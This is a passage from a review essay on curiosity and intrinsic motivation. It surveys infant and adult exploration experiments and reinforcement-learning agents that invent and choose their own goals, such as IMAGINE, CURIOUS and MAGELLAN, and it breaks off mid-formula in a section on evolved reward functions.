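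Infants could show this pattern because they prefer learning progress or simply because they prefer moderate surprise. If a toy appears at random half the time, each reveal carries about 1 bit of surprise, close to the amount infants prefer, even long after there is nothing left to learn about the toy. Kidd and colleagues left open whether the preference helps infants learn.

### A ball that goes through a wall

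Surprise also affects how infants handle objects. *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) reports four experiments with 110 infants aged 11 months. In one event, a toy rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall whose top the infant could see. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy was either resting against the wall or on the far side, as if it had gone straight through. Other infants saw a toy apparently jump from one hiding place to another, or hang in the air after someone pushed it off a ledge.

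The first three experiments tested learning. After the event, an experimenter showed the infant that the toy made a sound, such as a squeak. Infants who had seen an impossible event later looked towards that toy when the sound played, while those who had seen an ordinary event showed no sign of connecting the sound with the toy. An unfamiliar sound did not have this effect, so the infants were not just staring at the odd toy. They also learned nothing about a different toy that the experimenter brought out after an impossible event, so the surprise had not simply made them more alert.

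In the fourth experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the toy from the event and a new one. After an ordinary event, they divided their time about equally. After an impossible event, they preferred the toy they had seen in it, although a novelty bonus would have favoured the new one. They also tended to bang a toy that had passed through a wall and to drop one that had hung in the air. With only ten infants in each group, the separate comparisons are weak evidence (p = 0.029 for banging and 0.056 for dropping), but there was stronger evidence for an overall link between the type of event and the type of action (p = 0.004).

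An agent rewarded for surprise would also go back to the toy, to be surprised again. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, tested whether infants are instead trying to find out what happened. They first repeated the earlier result with 46 infants, who had 30 seconds to explore the two toys. Those who had seen the toy pass through the wall explored it for 3.8 seconds longer than the new toy, compared with 0.1 seconds for those who had seen the wall stop it. Another 20 infants saw the toy pass through the wall, and then the experimenter turned the wall round to reveal a large hole. These infants did not prefer the toy, and on average explored the new one for 1.6 seconds longer. A repeat with 20 more infants also found no preference for the toy, although the difference from infants who saw no hole was borderline (p = 0.05).

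The playroom agent loses interest in an event by repeating it until its predictions improve, whereas these infants lost interest after seeing a hole in the wall, before they had touched the toy. Their behavior is closer to information gain, since the hole left less to find out, but it requires a learner who can work out what the hole means. Perez and Feigenson think the hole did not simply distract the infants, because they looked at the wall for about as long whether or not it had a hole, and longer looking went with less interest in the toy only when there was a hole.

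According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, developmental psychologists still disagree about whether infants look longer at impossible events merely because those scenes have distinctive visual features. That doubt applies less to the hole experiments, because infants with and without an explanation saw the same impossible event.

These results are in some tension with the animations. A toy passing through a wall is extremely surprising, so by Kidd and colleagues' curve, infants should look away from it. Perhaps infants see one odd event in a familiar setting as explicable but a run of odd events as random. None of these experiments tested that idea.

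### Getting better at something

Learning progress is easier to test in people who can choose between activities. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 adults an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth the answer was random, so nobody could learn it.

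In a study by Ten and colleagues, players took 15 compulsory turns with each of four families, then 250 turns with whichever families they chose. They received a flat payment of $1. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and warned them of a test. They gave the other 186 no goal.

| Monster family | Share of free turns, players told to learn | Share of free turns, players given no aim |
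|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One useful feature, one irrelevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Of the players who had instructions, 88 (45%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 (28%) of the others. But the instructed players also spent over a third of their time on the family that nobody could learn, which an agent that sought only learning progress would have left.

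Ten and colleagues then fitted each player's choices with a formula:

attraction of a family = w₁ × recent success + w₂ × recent progress

Recent success is how often the player guessed correctly in the last 15 turns with that family. Recent progress is the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those turns, so a player who went from 50% to 80% correct has progress of 0.3. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from player to player. For over 70% of players in each group, this formula did better than success alone, progress alone or random choice, even after a penalty for its extra weight.

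This is good evidence that people track their progress, but not that most of them seek it. The average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06 after normalisation, with standard deviations above 0.6). Some players were strongly drawn to progress, and others probably avoided it.

Of the players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were worst at. But nobody assigned players to these strategies, so people who learn quickly may just have more progress to follow.

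The evidence from young children is less clear. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), four-year-olds played hide-and-seek on a touchscreen with three characters, some of whom hid less predictably than others. The children got no reward for finding a character and could switch to another whenever they liked. When they switched, the 87 children in the analysis tended to choose the character they had played with less. There was weaker evidence that they also favoured the one that offered more learning progress. Children who improved at the game were less likely to leave a character while they were making progress with it. But the group as a whole did not improve significantly, so many of the children had little progress to follow. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Contributions of expected learning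 progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that both progress and novelty influenced adults' choices.

### Fifty random pictures

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave adults a task closer to the mazes that researchers build for curious agents, including a version of the noisy-TV problem. Participants saw a picture with three grey discs under it, and clicking a disc brought up another picture. Of the 61 pictures, or states, three were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, six formed a path to the goals, and two were traps whose only exit led back to the start of the path.

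At the fourth picture on the path, one disc led to any of the other 50 pictures with equal probability. From each of those, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals and what each was worth. Modirshanechi and colleagues had secretly arranged for each person to reach the same goal every time, by giving the other two a chance of roughly one in a hundred million. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. The 2-franc group therefore had good reason to keep looking for something better, while the 4-franc group had no reason to.

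The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time among the random pictures. Their searches did not get shorter between the second round and the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random pictures, although they had already found the best goal. Few of them could have been lost, because at least 75% of participants got each link of the main path right when they later drew a map.

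Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people for inattention because they took more than three times their group's average number of actions. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If some of them were exploring, the published figures understate how much people explore when they have no money to gain from it.

The researchers compared four models of these choices. All four included a monetary reward, and three added an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or information gain. The novelty model fitted most participants best, and the information-gain model came second. By the last round, the novelty model correctly predicted over 60% of clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

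These rewards fade at very different rates. The novelty of a picture was

novelty = −ln(share of all visits so far that were to this picture)

Suppose someone has made 200 clicks, half of them among the random pictures. Each random picture has come up about twice, a share of 0.01, so its novelty is ln 100, or 4.6. A picture on the path that has come up 20 times has a share of 0.1 and a novelty of 2.3. After 2,000 clicks in the same proportions, both novelty values are unchanged, but information gain about where the discs lead shrinks as evidence accumulates. Someone who wanted only information should therefore visit the random pictures less and less, which the 2-franc group did not do.

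This does not rule out information gain. The results of 101 discs are random, and someone who studied each disc separately could keep learning for a long time. The simulated agents that sought information gain did explore less over time, but people may learn more slowly than those agents did. The 2-franc group was also looking for goals it knew existed. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that this search made sense and argue only that people overdid it. They describe their models, which have up to 27 adjustable parameters, as summaries of behaviour and do not claim that the best one shows how people think.

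A smaller, simpler experiment separates novelty from surprise. In *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, Caligiore, Mustile and colleagues (2015) let 24 adults bring up images by looking at one of two red discs. One disc always produced a new photograph in the same place, and the other produced a familiar blue rectangle in an unpredictable place. Participants who worked out what the discs did chose the photographs on an average of 35 out of 50 trials. When both discs produced the rectangle, they showed no preference for the disc that put it in unpredictable places. But novelty may not explain the whole preference for photographs, because a photograph of an animal may be more interesting than a blue rectangle even when it isn't new.

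It is uncertain how much of this applies to children. Modirshanechi and colleagues' participants were 24 years old on average, had answered an advertisement on a Swiss technical university's website, and were searching for money in the experiment. Adults have also had years to learn that unexplored places sometimes contain better things. The four-year-olds' preference for less familiar characters agrees with the adult results, but the infants looked away from very unpredictable events, unlike the adults who kept returning to the random pictures.

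This contrast may have more to do with control than with age. The infants could only watch, whereas the adults could choose when to see another random picture. Modirshanechi and colleagues say it is unclear whether searching for a goal and passive viewing involve the same mechanisms. A direct test would let children explore a region with random outcomes and leave when they liked.

### Games with needless rules

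In all these experiments, a researcher supplied the toys, monsters or pictures, and people chose only which ones to attend to. Children at play also decide what counts as winning. A child may decide to walk to the kitchen stepping only on dark tiles, and start again if she touches a light one. She knows the floor well, so the walk offers little novelty or surprise, and her rule makes the kitchen harder to reach.

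Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, found this kind of needless effort in three experiments with preschool children. The children took inefficient actions as a sign that someone else was playing. In their own play, they made fetching and searching harder than necessary, for example by jumping for a target out of reach or searching a larger space. Four- and five-year-olds given a practical task in the same surroundings acted efficiently, so they understood that there was an easier way. Children as young as three were also efficient once they had taken on a needless difficulty, jumping straight up or checking neighbouring places in order. Chu and Schulz call such play conditionally rational, meaning rational given what the child has decided to value.

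*Explore, Exploit, Create* reports similar behaviour in a free-play experiment. The 140 adults and 19 children aged three to eight invented many different goals and made some effort to achieve them, without any outside reward.

*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that such goals are useful even when they bring no information about the world. A goal, even a silly or impossible one, gives people something to test their plans and ideas against, which can lead them to ideas beyond what they already know or can observe. If so, a reward for surprise or information misses much of what is valuable in human play.

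People's goals can also be more complicated than those of the playroom agent, whose targets were all single events such as a light coming on. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games with scores. They represented each game as a short computer program that calculates a reward from a record of what the player did. Such a program can combine conditions and put them in order. For example, it could give a point for each ball that lands in a bin, but only if the player threw it from behind the desk. They also built a model that generates new programs. When the new programs were similar in kind to the human ones, human judges could not tell the resulting games from those people had invented.

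Supporters of intrinsic-reward models can answer much of this objection. Their models can account for needless effort, because an agent will make the effort whenever the intrinsic reward outweighs it. The efficiency that Chu and Schulz observed also resembles that of an option, whose policy gets better at reaching its target even if the target is pointless.

Learning progress can explain why a child would want a harder rule. A child who has walked to the kitchen many times no longer gets better at it, but she can get better at doing it while stepping only on the dark tiles. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, call this autotelic exploration, in which a learner invents goals that are new but still learnable and then pursues them. They note that children use language to imagine new situations in play, and that some artificial agents likewise make new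 goals by recombining descriptions they have learned.

Something must also make some invented goals more attractive than others. A child who can make up any scoring rule could give herself a point for every breath, but she would soon be bored. Expected progress is a reasonable explanation for her boredom, because she can't expect to get better at this game.

This reply risks explaining too much, because one can imagine an intrinsic reward that would lead a child to do anything she does. The learning-progress explanation can at least be tested, since it implies that children should drop a made-up rule once they have mastered it or found that they cannot improve. In Chu and colleagues' view, a goal can remain worthwhile even if the child can never achieve it. Ten and colleagues measured progress, but they offered players a fixed menu of four activities. Their results help explain how people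 choose among goals they already have, but not how a child comes up with the rule about dark tiles.

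## How does an agent invent goals and pick among them?

A child who walks to the kitchen stepping only on the dark tiles has to think of that rule and then find it worth trying. Researchers who build artificial agents usually treat these as separate problems, and they have made much more progress on choosing goals than on inventing them.

### From a reward to a target

An agent rewarded only for surprise has no specific outcome to aim for. A robot arm may keep knocking cubes off a table until it can predict the falls, but nothing in its program represents "cube on the floor" as a goal. The robot therefore cannot check whether it has succeeded or is improving, and nobody can later ask it to do the same thing again.

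The playroom agent had targets, but it needed a separate option for each one, which is impractical when a target can be any position of a cube on a table.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates its own goals and learns to reach them. Each goal consists of z, a compact numerical description such as the coordinates where a cube should end up, and R, a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. The agent acts through a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses each action from both the current state and z. A single neural network can then learn to push the cube to any point on the table, and what it learns about one point helps with the others, including points it has never practised.

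The survey describes a loop that most of these agents follow:

1. The agent observes the starting state, with the cube in the middle of the table.
2. It samples a goal from its goal space, such as the cube in the left corner.
3. It acts on its goal-conditioned policy for one episode and stores what happened.
4. It takes a batch of stored steps and replaces some of their goals with other goals.
5. Its internal reward function scores each step against the goal now attached to it, and the agent uses these rewards to improve its policy.
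6. It updates its goal space, its reward function and its rule for sampling goals.

Few agents do all of step 6. Many start with a goal space and a reward function that a person wrote, and learn only which goals to try and how to reach them. The survey still calls these agents autotelic because it uses the word for any agent that selects its own goals.

The definition of an autotelic agent is easy to meet, as one of the survey's examples shows. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, picks a setting before each episode that controls how much intrinsic reward counts against the game score. Its designers did not describe this setting as a goal. Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic, with no change to the program, if we call the setting a goal and count the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent. Singh and colleagues drew a similar boundary when they put the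 critic inside the organism.

### Learning from a miss

An agent that sets itself precise goals will fail at nearly all of them at first. If, for example, it earns a reward only when a cube reaches the chosen spot, it may learn nothing from thousands of failed attempts.

Step 4 of the loop handles this with hindsight relabelling. Suppose the robot aims for the left corner but pushes the cube to the right edge, so it gets no reward. The program then replaces "left corner" with "right edge" in the stored record and recomputes the rewards. The same movements now count as a success, and the policy learns to push a cube to the right edge. In the usual version, Hindsight Experience Replay, the new goal is often an outcome from later in the same episode.

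Relabelling works because a push moves the cube the same way whatever the robot was aiming for. It also needs a learning algorithm that can improve the policy for one goal using actions chosen for another, as the playroom agent's intra-option learning could. With relabelling, the agent can learn even from an accidental result that it has never aimed for.

The method works only if the agent can compute the reward for the substitute goal, which usually requires access to the whole reward function. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two more assumptions specific to Hindsight Experience Replay: each goal is either achieved or not, and a known function gives the one goal that each state achieves. A cube's coordinates satisfy both, but descriptions in words fit less well because many different sentences are true of the same scene.

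According to *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), the method also produces a curriculum without anyone designing one. The first substitute goals are easy, since the agent reached them by moving randomly, and later ones tend to lie closer to the agent's intended goals. But this progression can stall. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance from the start. A robot that has only pushed cubes around a table has no record of one cube resting on another, so relabelling cannot teach it to stack them.

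### Practising what is improving

An agent benefits from choosing its goals well. One common rule favours goals of intermediate difficulty, on the reasoning that an agent learns little from very easy or very hard ones. This rule has a version of the noisy-TV problem. An agent wins a coin toss half the time however much it practises, so winning the toss always appears to be a goal of ideal difficulty.

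Learning progress, here the change in how often the agent reaches a goal, avoids this in principle. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used it to divide a simulated robot arm's practice among several kinds of goal:

share of practice = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |progress on this goal| / (sum of |progress| over all goals)

N is the number of goals, and ε is the fraction of practice that the agent spreads evenly across them. With ε set to 0.2, the agent might divide its practice among three goals as follows.

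| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 7% |
| Push a cube to a point | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 87% |
| Stack two cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

Each goal gets a third of the evenly spread 20%, and pushing also gets the remaining 80%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The even part is needed because stacking may become learnable once the robot can push and lift, and the robot can detect this only if it sometimes tries to stack.

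The vertical bars in the formula mean that a decline counts as much as an improvement. This matters because neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one. If success at moving the gripper slips from 0.95 to 0.85 while pushing improves as before, the gripper's share rises from 7% to 33% and pushing's share drops to 60%. In one run of the CURIOUS experiment, the arm began to fail at placing a cube after about 80,000 episodes, so the program practised that skill more.

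Colas and colleagues also caused a failure on purpose. After the arm had learned four kinds of goal, they shifted its perception of one cube, which made it miss. An agent that chose goals by learning progress regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose at random. In another test, they added up to seven kinds of impossible goal, such as pushing cubes that moved randomly out of the arm's reach. With all seven added, an agent choosing at random spends nearly two thirds of its practice on impossible goals. The advantage of following progress grew as they added more of them.

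The agent has to estimate its progress from a limited number of successes and failures. The CURIOUS agent spent a tenth of its episodes testing itself, and compared its success rate in the latest tests with its rate in an equal number of earlier ones. If each group holds 25 tests and success depends on a coin toss, the two rates will differ by about 0.11 on average through luck alone. If the coin toss were added to the three goals in the table, it would get about a third of the practice for an apparent change of 0.11. Lucky and unlucky streaks can both increase its share, because the formula ignores the sign of the change.

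Larger groups of tests reduce this error. With 400 tests in each, the average difference falls to about 0.03, but the agent takes much longer to detect real changes. Colas and colleagues found that even their own estimates lagged, so the arm kept practising skills it had mastered and was slow to start on those that had just become learnable.

Repeatedly testing an agent on each goal to measure its progress becomes impractical when there are many thousands of goals. The CURIOUS agent kept its list short by tracking progress on whole kinds of goal, such as pushing, which the researchers defined by hand. It chose the exact target position at random. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) applied learning progress to collecting items in *Minecraft*, testing the agent on each item. Combined with a bonus for obtaining items that the agent could not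 yet reliably get, this method did far better than choosing items evenly.

Agents that choose their own goals need to coordinate when a goal takes more than one of them to achieve. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, studied pairs of agents that drew goals at random from a fixed set, some of which required both agents. Agents that chose independently failed to master the full set. With ten goals, two such agents pick the same one only a tenth of the time. They did much better when one agent picked a goal and sent a message that the other used to choose its own. The agents learned what the messages meant by trying to increase their individual rewards.

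### Goals made of words

Coordinates are a poor way to express most of what a person might want to do. An agent could use images as goals, but an image fixes details that do not matter. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of walking to a garden. The agent should count this as done whatever the colour of the sky, but a picture of the garden might also require it to change the sky, which is impossible. A goal written as a sentence can omit such details, and an agent can recombine the words of sentences to form new goals.

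Agents that generate images of goals usually learn to do so from images they have already seen, so the goals resemble past results. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent designed to aim for things it has never seen happen. IMAGINE controls a hand in a simple two-dimensional world. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types, including animals, plants and furniture. The hand can move, grasp objects and make living things grow by bringing food or water to animals and only water to plants.

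A simulated "social partner" stands in for a parent. At the end of each episode, it gives true descriptions of what the agent has done, such as "grasp red cat", but it never gives instructions or rewards. The agent stores each new description as a possible goal. It also uses the descriptions to train its internal reward function, which predicts whether a sentence is true of a scene.

IMAGINE makes new goals by swapping words. If two known sentences differ in only one word, it treats those two words as interchangeable. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in their verbs, so it can turn the known sentence "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Once it starts imagining goals, it draws half of its goals from the imagined ones.

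IMAGINE's partner had described growing animals but never growing plants. Before the agent began to imagine goals, researchers tested it on growing plants, and it brought food as often as water, as it would for an animal. When it later set itself such goals, its reward function detected growth only after it had brought water. By pursuing these goals, the agent gradually learned to bring water more often, though nobody had told it that plants need water.

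Colas and colleagues tested agents on achievable goals that the partner had never mentioned. Agents that imagined goals succeeded at these 76% of the time on average, compared with 51% for agents that did not. Using random strings of known words as goals brought no significant improvement, so the gain came from recombining words sensibly and not just from having more goals.

More than half of the imagined goals were impossible. For example, the agent tried to make furniture grow by bringing it supplies, which the researchers compare to a child feeding a doll. The impossible goals did little harm at this rate, since imagining goals by swapping words worked as well as using a generator that produced exactly the held-back goals. But when the researchers increased the share of impossible goals, the benefit of imagining goals disappeared.

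IMAGINE also had considerable help from the partner, which supplied the objects that the agent's chosen goal required at the start of each episode. The researchers helped too, by building the agent's network to process each object separately in the same way, which makes it easier to apply what works on a lion to a tree. With an ordinary network that took in the whole scene at once, the success rate on the held-back goals was only 15% with imagination and 17% without. Inventing the sentence "grow green tree" helps only if the agent can already make a reasonable guess at what it means.

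### Choosing among 25,000 goals

Language can describe far more goals than an agent can practise, and many of them make no sense. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate learning progress on goals the agent has rarely or never tried.

They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. A goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, such as "Grow lion" when the agent sees water, a carrot seed, a baby lion and a baby cow. The agent has to water the seed, feed the carrot plant to the cow, and feed the cow to the lion, which takes at least ten actions in total. The same instruction is impossible to carry out if the scene has no water.

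Little-Zoo allows about 20 million such combinations. Gaven and colleagues used a sample of 25,000, of which 80% were impossible and 16% only required the agent to grasp something. Another 3.2% involved growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores, and only 0.1%, a few dozen goals, growing carnivores.

The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters, which learned by reinforcement learning. A second version of the same model read each goal and predicted the agent's chance of success, based on the results of recent episodes. The program also kept older versions of this predictor:

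estimated progress = |success predicted now − success predicted by an older version|

Suppose the agent gets better at growing carrots with practice. Because the predictor represents similar goals in similar ways, learning about this improvement may also raise its prediction for growing tomatoes, say from 0.2 to 0.6. The agent's estimated progress on tomatoes is then 0.4, even though it has never tried to grow one. Desvaux and colleagues describe this as a form of metacognition because one part of the system monitors what another part is learning and selects what it should practise.

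Gaven and colleagues judged that the obvious alternative, testing the agent on every goal, would take too much computation. Testing 25,000 goals once every 1,000 episodes would take 1.25 million tests in the first 50,000 episodes. They compared MAGELLAN with three methods that need less computation than this, running each method eight times for 500,000 episodes. The first chose goals at random. The second kept a separate record of successes for each goal, which provides little data because an agent can try each goal only 20 times on average. The third tracked progress in five groups that the researchers had defined, one for each of the four kinds of possible goal and one for all the impossible goals.

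MAGELLAN was the only method without these ready-made groups to reach at least 90% success on all four kinds of possible goal. The method with the groups learned faster still. Both methods eventually spent a fifth of their practice on random choices, but MAGELLAN picked a random goal, which involves growing a carnivore one time in a thousand, while the other method picked a random group, which involves it one time in five. Knowing how to group the goals therefore helps a lot, and MAGELLAN had to learn how.

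Gaven and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted the agent's success on goals that were not in its training set.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN's error | Error with separate records | Error with ready-made groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp something | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

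The perfect score that separate records got for carnivores is misleading. That method has no data on untried goals, so it predicted a success rate of 0 for all of them, which was correct for carnivores only because the agents it trained never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN and the ready-made groups both overestimated how well their agents would do on new carnivore goals.

The language model's existing knowledge of words was not enough to make these predictions useful. In a version that kept the predictor's language model fixed during training, the agent got no further than growing plants. The predictor had to learn which goals were similar for this agent in this world. In the full version, it learned to distinguish between impossible goals partly by what was missing, such as water.

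Gaven and colleagues warn against applying their results to real-world learning, since they tested only a small model in a tightly controlled setting. The Little-Zoo environment also suits the method unusually well, because goals with similar wording tend to need similar actions.

A well-chosen goal can still be hard to learn if it takes many steps. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used MAGELLAN to choose among 17 goals in Crafter, a simplified version of *Minecraft*, and turned each mastered goal into a skill. A language model picked a series of these skills, and a smaller network carried them out. The agent collected one piece of wood in 92% of attempts and four pieces in 91%, although it had never practised collecting four. A language model that chose every elementary action collected one piece in 80% of attempts and four in 7%, but it made a wooden pickaxe more often than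 the *HERAKLES* agent did, in 75% of attempts against 47%. All the agents in this comparison used MAGELLAN, so the differences reflect how they learned and reused skills, not how they chose their goals.

### What is new about the new goals

MAGELLAN picks goals from a list rather than inventing them, and the researchers added the new goals that appeared during the experiments. Carta and colleagues also state that their method assumes a goal space supplied from outside.

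IMAGINE produces new goals that its partner never mentioned, such as "Grow green tree." According to *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), this ability gives the agent some individuality. But every word in these goals came from the partner, and the sentences followed a few simple patterns built around going, grasping and growing. Colas and colleagues could print a complete list of the goals IMAGINE was able to imagine, so none of them were new to the researchers.

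Recombination can still lead to real discoveries, as it did with the plants, because each goal is in effect a guess about what is possible, which the agent tests by trying to achieve it. The designers' vocabulary limits which goals the agent can set, but it doesn't limit what the agent learns from trying them.

A larger vocabulary loosens this limit. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an agent that uses a language model to propose goals and to redescribe what the agent has done, so that accidental results can become goals too. Its goals can be anything the language model can express, which is more than the designers could list in advance. However, the model learned which goals are worth pursuing from text that people wrote, and the study focuses on goals relevant to humans.

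Even with all of this and the right words, IMAGINE could not have invented the rule about the dark tiles. All the reinforcement learning methods in the survey by Colas and colleagues determine success from a single state. IMAGINE could detect that a plant had grown only because its state description included the change since the start of the episode. Whether the child has kept to the dark tiles depends on every step she took, so an agent with that goal would need a reward function that takes the whole walk into account. Colas and colleagues found little work on building one.

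## What must be built in before anything can be interesting?

The words that IMAGINE learned from its partner limited the goals it could imagine. The playroom agent of 2004 had a much shorter list of interesting events, namely changes in the intensity of light and sound. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has "intrinsic or hardwired notions" of what is interesting, which they meant to suit many environments and not just one task.

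Any reward for curiosity depends on some choice of this kind. In animals, these choices probably came from natural selection. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to derive such choices from language models, whose training text includes a lot about what people find interesting.

### A playroom without sound

We can use the published algorithm to deduce what would happen if the list were shorter, but the following is not an experimental result.

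Suppose we delete sound from the list and change nothing else. The agent presses the blue block and music starts. The program no longer counts this as a salient event, so it sets the intrinsic reward to 0 and skips the step that creates an option, which runs only after a salient event. The same thing happens when the bell rings and when the monkey cries out. However long the agent plays, it will learn only two skills, turning the light on and turning it off.

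Music could still affect the agent indirectly. If the agent's state includes whether music is playing, flicking the light switch while music plays will be surprising for a while. The agent might then press the blue block so that it can flick the switch with music playing, but it would still have no option for turning on music.

An extrinsic reward for the monkey's cry would still work, since it trains the agent's behaviour directly. But the agent would have only its two light skills, so the sequence of 14 elementary actions would shrink to ten decisions, compared with four for the original agent.

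Deleting light would do less damage. The agent would still build skills for music, the bell and the monkey, and could learn to use the switch as a step within those skills. But it would have no separate light skill for the others to share.

In Barto and Şimşek's simplified playroom, turning on the music was the only salient event and the only skill the agent learned. The agent in the original playroom also ignored some things a child might enjoy. Pushing a block slid it to a neighbouring square, and kicking the ball rolled it to the marker. If the ball missed the bell, neither light nor sound changed, so the agent learned no skill for rolling it.

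### Choices that remain without a list

Rewards for novelty, prediction error or learning progress need no list of salient events, but their designers still restrict what can be interesting.

An agent's sensors set the first limit on what it can find interesting. Without a microphone, it cannot find a sound surprising, whichever formula it uses. The features it uses to measure novelty or prediction error determine which events count as repeats. That is why an agent using random network distillation got stuck on random patterns when the method's input was pixels, but not when it was the agent's position. The goal space similarly limits which goals an agent can set. An agent whose goals can specify only a cube's final position cannot try to move the cube quietly.

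The time scale matters too. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value with a discount factor of 0.99, but less than 0.003% with a factor of 0.9. At 0.9, an event that takes 100 steps to bring about would have almost no influence on what the agent does. An agent that measures progress over its last 20 attempts will probably miss a skill that improves over thousands of attempts.

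Designers also set the weight of each reward, and in Barto and Şimşek's experiments heavier intrinsic rewards slowed the agent down. Designers must also decide whether a novelty bonus should keep rising as novelty increases. Barto and Şimşek cite the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who suggested that moderate novelty is the most pleasant and that strong novelty becomes unpleasant.

### Letting selection choose the reward

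Designers can search for a reward function instead of writing one by hand. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed a framework for this search, modelled on evolution. In 2010 Singh, Jonathan Sorg and colleagues developed the framework and ran the simulations that Barto later described.

The framework separates reward from fitness. Reward is what the agent learns from during its life. Fitness is a score for the whole life, such as the number of meals eaten, and the learning algorithm does not use it. The optimal reward function is

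r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E averages over environments and over everything that could happen in them.

The search scores a reward function only by how well the agents that learn from it do on average across environments. Suppose agents with one reward function eat 50 meals in half of the environments and none in the rest, while agents with another eat 30 meals in every environment. The averages are 25 and 30, so the search picks the second.

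One candidate reward function rewards fitness directly, for instance by rewarding the agent for each meal. The optimal reward function cannot do worse than this on average, because the search includes this candidate. The experiments tested whether another reward function could do better.

In the first experiment, an agent moved around a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the food was available for one step and then disappeared. At each step, an open box had a 10% chance of closing and refilling with food. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

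Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The best reward functions were as follows.

| Situation | Reward with food throughout | Reward with food only in the second half |
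|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both functions reward opening a box as well as eating. In the second version, a hungry agent normally loses 0.05 per step but only 0.01 when it has just opened a box. This difference was enough to make the agent play with empty boxes for the first 10,000 steps, so when the food arrived, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them.

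In both versions, agents with the best reward function ate more over their lives than agents rewarded only for eating. The agents with the best function ran back and forth between the boxes, which took less time on average than waiting for one box to close, while those rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box. Some functions rewarded play too much, and their agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but often did not stop to eat.

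### Four hundred worms

The second experiment produced a reward for exploration. A simulated bird lived in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could detect it only from the same square. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward was

reward = w₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c)

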